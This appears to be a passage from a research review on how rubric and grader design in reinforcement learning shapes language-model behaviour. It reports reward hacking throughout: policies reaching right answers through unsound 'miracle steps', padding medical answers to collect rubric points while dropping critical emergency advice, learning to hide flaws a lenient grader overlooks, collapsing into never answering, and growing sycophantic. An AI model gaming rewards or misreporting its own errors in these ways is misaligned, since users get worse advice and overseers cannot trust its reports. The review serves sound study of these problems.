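The most lenient treatment of reasoning is to ignore it. With a reward for the final answer alone, a solution with a nonsensical derivation earns as much as a sound one. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at what a policy trained in this way writes. Human annotators found six kinds of flaw in solutions with right answers:

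- **Miracle steps.** The derivation fails, and then the right answer appears anyway. In one example, a solution works out x = −827 from a wrong equation and gives x = 73 on the next line, which is correct.
- **Overgeneralisation.** The solution tests a few small cases and declares the pattern true for all numbers.
- **Neglected conditions.** It divides by x without checking that x isn't zero.
- **Unverified assumptions.** It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters.
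- **Numerical coincidence.** It cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.
- **Irrelevant errors.** It gets a sign wrong, but the question asks only for the absolute value.

Miracle steps may come from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the policy answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems where its reasoning had other flaws. They suggest that the model saw some of these answers in its original training data, but note that the link is only a correlation. An answer-only reward reinforces miracle steps that reach the right answer, whether or not the answer was memorized.

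To see whether a different reward would help, they used PPO, not GRPO, to train two copies of the same four-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the other, a grader with a rubric for each problem gave a score from 0 to 10, which was rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, following instructions meant to catch the six flaws. For example, a rubric might give points for checking that a condition holds, or for stating how one step leads to the next. The grader was another small model, trained to reproduce Gemini's marks. All the strictness came from the rubric, since the grader's role line was only "You are a grade teacher" and its prompt asked for a "fair and reasonable score".

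Both policies attempted AIME 2024, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had the right answer and reasoning that Gemini judged sound. The answer-trained policy solved 26.7% of the problems and the rubric-trained policy solved 62.6%. When right answers counted regardless of reasoning, their scores were 31.2 and 21.3 points higher, respectively. The rubric-trained policy therefore found the right answer to more problems, and fewer of its successes counted only when the reasoning was ignored.

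Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Neglected conditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

One problem that shows the trade-off asks where a point started before six rounds of reflecting and shifting. The answer-trained policy mistook the three moves in each round for three rounds, so it undid only two of the six. Its answer was still right because any even number of rounds returns the point to its start. The rubric-trained policy proved that two rounds cancel out, used this to find the answer, and then made a harmless arithmetic mistake while checking its work.

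The 71% figure probably overstates how much the reasoning improved overall. The counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, because the rubric reward couldn't correct flaws in those. Such flaws weren't rare, as 17.6% of the solutions that the small grader scored 10 out of 10 were still unsound.

A smaller sample checked by hand shows a more modest change. Human annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions from the answer-trained policy (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33%). Mang and colleagues collected these labels to test Gemini's judgment, not to compare the policies, and these counts don't separate miracle steps from milder flaws. Both results could be true if training on the rubric mostly replaced serious flaws with milder ones.

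The experiment also replaces an answer check with a grader, a rubric and a finer scale all at once, instead of comparing two versions of a grader prompt. It shows that rewarding reasoning can change how a policy reasons, but a vaguer rubric or a more lenient grader might have had some of the same effect.

### Rewarding a policy for admitting its errors

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the policy for judging its own proofs accurately. They had noticed that a model tended to call its proof correct when it wrote and assessed the proof in the same response, even if a separate grader could easily find the flaws.

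Shao and colleagues began by training the grader. Experts marked a set of proofs with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and theirs. The grader could still give a bad proof the right mark and justify it with invented errors, so the team trained a second grader to check whether each alleged flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the mark. A poor result lowers the first grader's reward. On the second grader's scale, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before.

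They then trained the policy with GRPO. It writes a proof followed by an assessment of the proof, using the grader's own instructions. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the policy's mark for its own proof, and m is the quality of the policy's self-criticism, which is also 0, 0.5 or 1.

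| Grader's mark | Policy's own mark | Quality of self-criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 (invents a flaw) | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't solve a problem still gets a reward of 0.24 for explaining what is wrong with its attempt, and nothing for pretending the attempt is correct. A correct proof gets a much higher reward, so the best strategy is to find the flaws and fix them before answering.

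The overconfident assessments in the table get full marks for quality because the second grader checks only the flaws an assessment reports. It is instructed to accept an assessment that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the distance between s′ and s penalises a missed flaw, and that penalty depends on the grader having noticed the flaw.

If the grader gives 1 to a flawed proof, a policy that claims the proof is perfect gets a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly gives itself 0 gets 0.76. The formula rewards agreement with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is right. With a lenient grader, GRPO would train the policy to stop mentioning flaws that the grader overlooks.

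Shao and colleagues try to catch flaws the grader misses by running it many times on each new proof. If several runs give the same low mark for reasons that pass the second check, the proof gets that mark. If no run finds a genuine flaw, it gets a 1. These marks become training data for the next version of the grader, and in the last two rounds they replaced human marking entirely.

Experts judged that the final model, given a lot of extra computation at test time, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proof. But Shao and colleagues don't report any training runs that omitted either the self-assessment reward or the check on criticisms, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

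### What strictness costs

Strict graders also reject sound work. In Mang and colleagues' human-checked sample, Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 flawed solutions, but it flagged 93 of the 555 that people considered sound, or about one in six. Ma and colleagues' best grader scored proofs too low slightly more often than too high. Some of the proofs it scored too low had an early misstep that didn't affect the rest of the argument. In others, it deducted points twice for the same flaw or required a justification for every trivial step.

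Unusual proofs are especially likely to lose marks if the marking scheme assumes a particular method. Qu and colleagues' scheme for one geometry problem lists two approaches, both based on angles. A correct proof using coordinates would fit neither, and the strict prompt contains instructions both to give equivalent credit and to penalise missing steps, so the grader would have to choose between them. If three conventional proofs got 7 and the coordinate proof got 4, the coordinate proof's advantage would be −1.73, and training would push the policy away from a valid method.

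Shao and colleagues' grader can't give full marks to a proof that relies on a published theorem unless it also proves that theorem. This stops a policy from getting full marks by citing a theorem instead of proving the hard part, but it also penalises a normal way of writing mathematics.

Demanding rigour can even lead to more wrong answers. Qu and colleagues tried a procedure from *DeepSeekMath-V2* in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own solutions. On questions with a final answer, QED-Nano's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected correct solutions that skipped details or made reasonable simplifications, and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

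Mang and colleagues also warn that in long training runs, their grader stays the same while the policy improves, so it may undervalue sound arguments of a kind it never saw in its own training. Qu and colleagues suggest tightening the penalties gradually as the policy gets better, which would avoid giving zero to nearly every early attempt, but they haven't tested this.

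## Does partial credit teach a model to collect easy points?

Partial credit can teach a model to collect easy points, mainly when the reward gives points for each rubric item separately. The best-documented case is medical advice, where a policy trained this way covered more of the rubric but did much worse on criteria that doctors had written. However, some of the rewards that reduced the damage also gave partial credit, and a reward without partial credit can leave the policy with nothing to learn from on hard tasks.

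An answer can earn partial credit in two ways. It can meet some criteria and miss others, or it can half meet a single criterion, like the 0.5 in the ship prompt. Even when the grader can only answer yes or no, an answer that meets six of ten equal criteria still earns 0.6. (A grader that credits half-met criteria by mistake is a different problem.)

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

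Suppose someone writes that their father suddenly can't lift his left arm and is slurring his words. These are signs of a stroke, so the most important advice is to call an ambulance. An invented rubric might have these ten criteria, with their weights in brackets:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Getting help | 1. Says to call an ambulance now (5); 2. Names stroke as the likely cause (2); 3. Says to note when the symptoms began (2) |
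| While waiting | 4. Says not to give food or drink (2); 5. Says not to give aspirin (2); 6. Says to stay with him (1) |
| Background | 7. Lists other signs of stroke (3); 8. Explains why doctors scan the brain (3); 9. Lists risk factors (3); 10. Describes recovery (2) |

Answer A meets criteria 1 to 6 and scores 14 of 25 points. Answer B omits the ambulance but adds other signs of stroke and the brain scan, and it scores 15. The points for two easy additions outweigh those for the ambulance, the one decision that mattered. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation.

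Answer C also leaves out the ambulance but meets all nine other criteria. The table shows the three answers' scores when the software combines the same verdicts in different ways.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Three groups | Essential criterion as a gate | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: criteria 1 to 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| B: criteria 2 to 8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| C: criteria 2 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

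In the "three groups" column, an answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in that group, and nothing otherwise. Answer B loses all credit for the getting-help group and for the background group, which it covered only in part. Answer C still beats A because the group scores are added together, and a complete background section is worth more than getting help.

The gate comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). It sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. Here the ambulance criterion is the only essential one. Increasing its weight could also put A first, but the weight would have to be above 11 for A to beat C.

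Grouping also changes what a policy gains by improving on one criterion. Under a weighted sum, always mentioning risk factors instead of never doing so adds 3/25, or 0.12, to the average reward, whatever else the answer contains. With groups, the gain is

(weight of the group / total weight) × (chance that the answer meets every other criterion in the group).

If the policy includes each of the other three background items half the time, independently, including risk factors adds an average of only 11/25 × 0.5³, or about 0.06. If it already meets criteria 2 and 3 nine times in ten each, meeting the ambulance criterion adds 9/25 × 0.9², or 0.29, compared with 0.20 under the sum. A policy therefore gains little from isolated easy items and more from finishing a nearly complete group.

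### A medical policy that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether policies exploit compensation. The main policy was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps on medical questions from RubricHub, a dataset with machine-written rubrics. The grader, Doubao-mini, judged each criterion, and GRPO used the weighted sum of those judgments as the reward.

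Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It measured rubric coverage with detailed criteria specific to each conversation, much like those used in training. It measured appropriateness with separate criteria that practising physicians had agreed on and the policy had never trained on. These include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in the text.

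Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

When graders compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on the grader. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 8 with Doubao-lite, which is related to the training grader. The larger figure is more credible because DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65).

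To find the cause, the researchers trained more policies without changing the text of any criterion. Each figure for a trained policy is an average of three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
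| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Using one overall score, the implicit aggregation that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, recovered slightly more. Coverage rose in both cases, so the recovery wasn't just a result of the policies learning less.

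Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting or duplicate criteria hardly helped either. In the stroke example, tripling the weight of the ambulance criterion would be enough to put A first, but the real medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each, which may leave too many easy points elsewhere.

The stronger KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. The penalty worked better with a grouped and rewritten rubric. With the penalty at 0.01, this combination reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, a better compromise than any weighted sum in the table.

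The researchers also checked the results with a different grader, GPT-5.6-luna, which ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This tests only the evaluation, because Doubao-mini supplied the rewards throughout training.

In medicine, ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers did better than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the best reinforcement learning runs. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six, so choosing answers with a rubric doesn't by itself cause the damage. However, fine-tuning lowered scores more on some other subjects, including a 12-point drop for a larger model on a set of graduate-level science questions.

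### The incentive was visible before training

A developer can detect this problem without training a policy. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them to resemble what trained policies do, and had the grader mark them again. The table shows the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. ProRubric is the paper's grouped and rewritten rubric.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
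|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its key advice and gaining one empty mention. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for the mention but didn't increase the penalty for deleting the advice, probably because many of the groups had already failed and had no credit left to lose. Even harmless rewording changed the reward by about a point, so the smallest changes in the table may mean nothing.

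The needless test is a different kind of problem because the rubric had no criterion against it. The weighted sum therefore deducted almost nothing for it, and changing how the verdicts are combined can't add the missing criterion.

### Groups with failure clauses

ProRubric tries to solve both problems. Before training, a language model sorts a rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's credit however good the rest of the answer is. The grader then decides, yes or no, whether the answer satisfies each paragraph.

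One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

- recognising an emergency (weight 59)
- explaining possible causes (118)
- describing the examination and tests (36)
- communicating clearly (20).

The first group fails if, for example, the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation or presents the situation as non-urgent.

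The policy trained with this reward scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, 10.8 and 2.9 points higher than the policy trained with the weighted sum. It answered the question about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both physicians' criteria. It still scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 80% of decided pairs.

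The failure clauses probably contributed little in medicine. Removing most of them lowered appropriateness to 34.5, a change about as large as the variation between runs.

The paper attributes the remaining loss to compensation between groups. The reward does allow this, since an answer to the car accident rubric that doesn't recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of 233 points (75%). But merging everything into one group, which leaves no group scores to add up, gave almost the same appropriateness (36.9), as did using a single overall score.

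A more likely cause is that the grader gives higher scores for extra material regardless of how the criteria are combined. When the researchers added correct but unrequested material to 35 medical answers, the weighted sum rose by 41 points and the ProRubric reward by 49.

In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, with as much weight as an average group. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, appropriateness rose to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall in either case. The researchers note that the comparison is a little unfair because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that such failures come partly from what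 rubrics leave out.

An experiment in the appendix complicates the case against partial credit. The researchers kept ProRubric's groups, paragraphs, failure clauses and weights, but had the grader mark each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 instead of yes or no, then divided the mark by 3 to get the credit. The policy trained this way scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, practically the same as with yes-or-no marks.

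So partial credit for a group did no measurable harm. The overall score from 1 to 10 also gives partial credit, and it did equally well. Unlike the weighted sum, these two rewards and the strict groups give no credit for a single criterion on its own. The researchers don't claim that requiring every criterion in a group works better than grading the group by degrees.

### Where no collapse occurred

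The same reward improved creative and practical writing. To compare subjects, the researchers scored 200 answers from each subject on four general criteria, such as whether the answer dealt with the main request first and avoided padding. The last two columns show how often each grader preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding pairs the grader could not decide.

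| Subject | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained (%) | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66 | 94 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1 | 90 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24 | 45 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0 | 1 |

Only medicine shows a clear collapse on every measure. In dialogue, both graders preferred the trained policy despite its lower score. In science, the graders disagreed almost completely. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the graders seem to have weighed completeness and focus differently.

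The rubrics explain part of the pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science. A science criterion might require a derivation, which a policy can't fake with a single term. But adding unrequested material raised the reward substantially in all four subjects, including writing, where quality rose anyway. The paper doesn't explain this.

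Users may also want breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how thoroughly a model answers research questions, the policy trained with the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric's answers sometimes left out niche methods that the weighted-sum policy listed.

### Paying for precision as well as coverage

Another remedy keeps the weighted sum but penalizes padding. Rubric coverage resembles recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

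The FORK method first splits the answer into sentences. For each criterion the answer meets, the grader identifies the sentences responsible, and those sentences split one point of credit. If three sentences say the same thing, each gets a third. The grader then chooses a threshold and counts sentences with credit below it as unnecessary. It checks separately whether each sentence is correct.

The reward combines precision P and recall R:

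reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. With β = 1, an answer with recall of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 earns 0.32, while one with 0.5 on both earns 0.5. A plain average would reward the two answers equally, so high recall could again make up for low precision.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

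| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The coverage-only policy beat the untrained model just 3% of the time. In one example, it answered a question about coughs, signed off with "Stay well!" and then started answering again, several times. Adding two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and correct, barely helped when the software simply added their scores to the total, possibly because they were too small a share of a long rubric.

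FORK won 68% of the comparisons but lost about three points of recall. With β = 1.25, recall matched the coverage-only policy's at 35.8 and precision was 49.0. When Ryu and colleagues tried a plain average instead, precision rose to 55.3 but recall fell to 26.2, as one would expect from the formula.

A simpler reward led to almost as high a win rate. For this reward, the grader judged whether the policy's answer was better than the untrained model's, taking coverage, necessity and correctness into account. But the policy trained this way covered less of the rubric, with a recall of 27.5.

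The benefit extended to science, with some loss of breadth. On ResearchQA, the policy trained with FORK won 67.1% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the coverage-only policy won 16.1%. However, the FORK policy's recall was lower, at 58.9 versus 64.4.

FORK still depends on the rubric, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps meet some criterion. Including a useful warning that the rubric's author forgot would lower a response's reward. The training grader's judgments of necessity also correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models, though the method of sharing out credit worked better than asking the grader directly.

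### All or nothing

A developer can stop points on some criteria from making up for failures on others by rewarding only answers that meet every criterion. The software applies this rule after the grader has marked each criterion, whereas the exam graders withheld partial credit because they were instructed to.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this all-or-nothing rule with fractional credit. Llama 4 Maverick was trained to follow complicated instructions, such as recommending five to eight hikes in order of duration, with each time in a set format. The fractional reward was the share of criteria the answer met, and a hybrid reward was the average of the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards. The scores are the percentage of test answers that met every criterion.

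| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier turns of a conversation | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

All-or-nothing credit scored highest overall, but the result is less clear than the averages suggest. Fractional credit was best by 8 points at following instructions from earlier in a conversation, but on complex instructions it left the model worse than before training. The hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. The test also used the all-or-nothing rule, which favours a model trained with it.

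He and colleagues suggest that fractional credit lets in more of the grader's mistakes on individual criteria. But all-or-nothing credit could be more vulnerable to those mistakes. If a grader correctly recognises a met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a ten-criterion question passes all ten checks only about 60% of the time.

The main argument for fractional credit is that a policy needs some successes to learn from. If an answer has a 60% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, only 0.6% of answers will meet all ten. With all-or-nothing scoring, about 95% of groups of eight answers would then contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that even with a 10% success rate, 43% of such groups give no signal.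 Gates have the same weakness when no answer in the group meets the essential criterion.

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a reward that required an exact match with the correct answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps. Replacing it with a score for overlapping words produced a usable signal within five steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merging all the criteria into one yes-or-no verdict had a milder effect. Rewards were identical within about two thirds of the response groups, and the policy's coverage was 1.5 points lower than when the criteria were split into several groups.

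In *T1*, a larger example, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. Programs, not a language model, graded the results with a series of tests. With a pass-or-fail reward, the success rate on a standard set of tasks rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%. With a reward for each test passed, another run rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The runs also differed in their starting model and training tasks, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

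The reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20 on every task. Passing 10 of 20 tests earned 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earned 0.1, to reflect the extra work of passing more tests. The fixed divisor mattered because training used PPO with one attempt per task. In standard GRPO, the choice of divisor would cancel out. The reward could also encourage a policy to collect points. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, the policy kept working longer to pass more tests, although this runaway growth did not occur in the main run.

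### Credit for "I don't know"

A policy can also earn partial credit by admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns c, and a wrong answer earns −k. A policy that is right with probability q earns q − k(1 − q) on average by answering. This is more than c when

q > (c + k) / (1 + k).

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that GRPO then treats a made-up answer and an honest "I don't know" as equally bad. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same threshold because they are the same rewards shifted and rescaled.

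*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several values of c, with k fixed at 1, by training two small models with GRPO on medical exam questions. Each question had four possible answers plus an "I don't know" option. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

| c | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
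| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models said "I don't know" more often when that answer earned more credit. At a threshold of 25%, neither model ever said it, which makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. With c at 0.3, Qwen's rates of wrong and right answers both fell by 17 percentage points from before training. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table aren't reliable.

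Granite's failure to answer any questions doesn't fit the formula, since a model that abstained according to its confidence would still answer the easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If answering everything earns less on average than answering nothing, training can lower a model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it would get right. The average reward still rises, so the run appears to be going well.

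All eight runs by Jha and colleagues are consistent with this. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, below the 50% and 65% thresholds at which it stopped answering most or all questions. Qwen got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and never stopped answering. Che and colleagues also produced the collapse directly in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve.

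The opposite failure occurs when a model never says "I don't know". On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite almost never did so before training, and reinforcement learning with c at −0.25 left the rate at zero. GRPO can't reward a response that doesn't appear in any group of sampled responses.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty a developer chose. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and "I don't know" earns 0, so that the policy should answer only when it is more than 82% confident. Once the policy rarely answers, a typical group of eight responses that contains any answer has only one, and the other seven say "I don't know". GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that training on such groups therefore favors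 answering whenever the policy is more than 50% confident.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards "I don't know" as much as a right answer, so a model could score well by never answering. With a moderate KL penalty, however, the model mainly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Che and colleagues are less optimistic about the penalty because, in their analysis, its effect weakens as the model stops answering, so it may not be able to reverse a collapse into silence.

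They propose having the model always answer during training and also report its confidence, r. Alongside a reward for being right, the model receives 1 − (Y − r)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives 0.19 from this part of the reward, and one given with 30% confidence receives 0.91. On average, the model gets the most reward by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the software withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below the developer's threshold. In their experiments, this made the models answer more questions, with better accuracy and better-calibrated confidence.

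## Do models trained under differently worded graders behave differently?

Models trained under differently worded graders behave differently, but by widely varying amounts. In experiments that changed only the grader's instructions, the effects ranged from a shift of about three percentage points on one measure to a policy that wrote only titles instead of essays.

Few experiments have trained models under graders that differ only in wording. Researchers have mostly tested role lines without training a policy, and the medical experiments on partial credit mainly kept the criteria fixed and changed how the software combined the verdicts. Many other studies changed the grader model, the training data or several stages of training along with the wording, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed.

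### Rubrics that emphasise or suppress a value

The cleanest test is in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for a correction or a qualification.

An automated search went through 3,602 values, derived from a taxonomy of the values that appear in real conversations with AI models, to find those likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. The 20 it selected include harmless-sounding values such as supportiveness, empathy, user-centricity and social harmony. A rubric that makes supportiveness a criterion can reward answers that validate the user's view or soften a necessary correction.

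Each value had a pair of rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it. The team trained the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each rubric with GRPO, keeping the grader and settings the same, then tested the policies on messages written to invite misplaced agreement. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing ones, and scored 0.17 higher on a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

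These effects are modest, and the search had picked the values to produce them. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Each pair also compares two extremes, so adding a line about empathy to an ordinary rubric would probably have a smaller effect. For comparison, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, without any training.

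### A grader with a favourite animal

A role line can affect a policy even when it has nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the policies wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The grader was a copy of the policy's starting model. In half of the experiments, the only change to the copy was a system prompt such as "You love elephants. The elephant is your favorite animal". In the other half, the researchers fine-tuned the preference into the grader. The reward was the probability the grader assigned to each list, and the format rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

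Kim and Choi paired every run with another that had the same starting weights and training prompts but a grader that preferred a different animal. They tested 48 combinations of policy, animals, type of list and way of giving the grader its preference. Two failed a check on the lists. In 17 of the other 46, the policy's own preferences clearly moved towards its grader's animal, sometimes after it had written only numbers.

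As a side effect, each animal's role line made the grader give slightly higher scores to lists with larger or smaller numbers, or with made-up words that shared letters with the animal's name. In some combinations, reinforcing the lists that gained from this also nudged the policy towards the animal. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two graders, the effect disappeared.

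The preference sometimes transferred even when the role line did not express love for the animal. When the researchers retested six combinations, the preference transferred in five with a prompt that expressed love for the animal, in three with one that expressed hatred, and in two with one that only mentioned the animal.

The shifts were small. Several were close to 0.035 on the paper's measure, which means that the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired runs. The policies' actual choices of animal barely changed. The policies had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The reward was a finely graded probability, and a grader that gave whole-number scores would probably transmit much less of this signal. The researchers detected no transfer from graders of a different model family.

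### Weak, expert and evolving prompts

The most striking effect of a grader prompt was in essay writing. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) proposed Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second model rewrites the grader prompt while the policy trains. To test it, they also trained policies under several fixed prompts.

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained with PPO on about 26,000 writing tasks. The grader was a Qwen2.5 model with either 32 or 72 billion parameters. Every ten batches, a second model read a sample of tasks and essays with the current rubric and the grader's marks. It checked for marking errors and loopholes, proposed a more detailed rubric for each sampled essay, and merged the proposals into one. Each run included 40 revisions.

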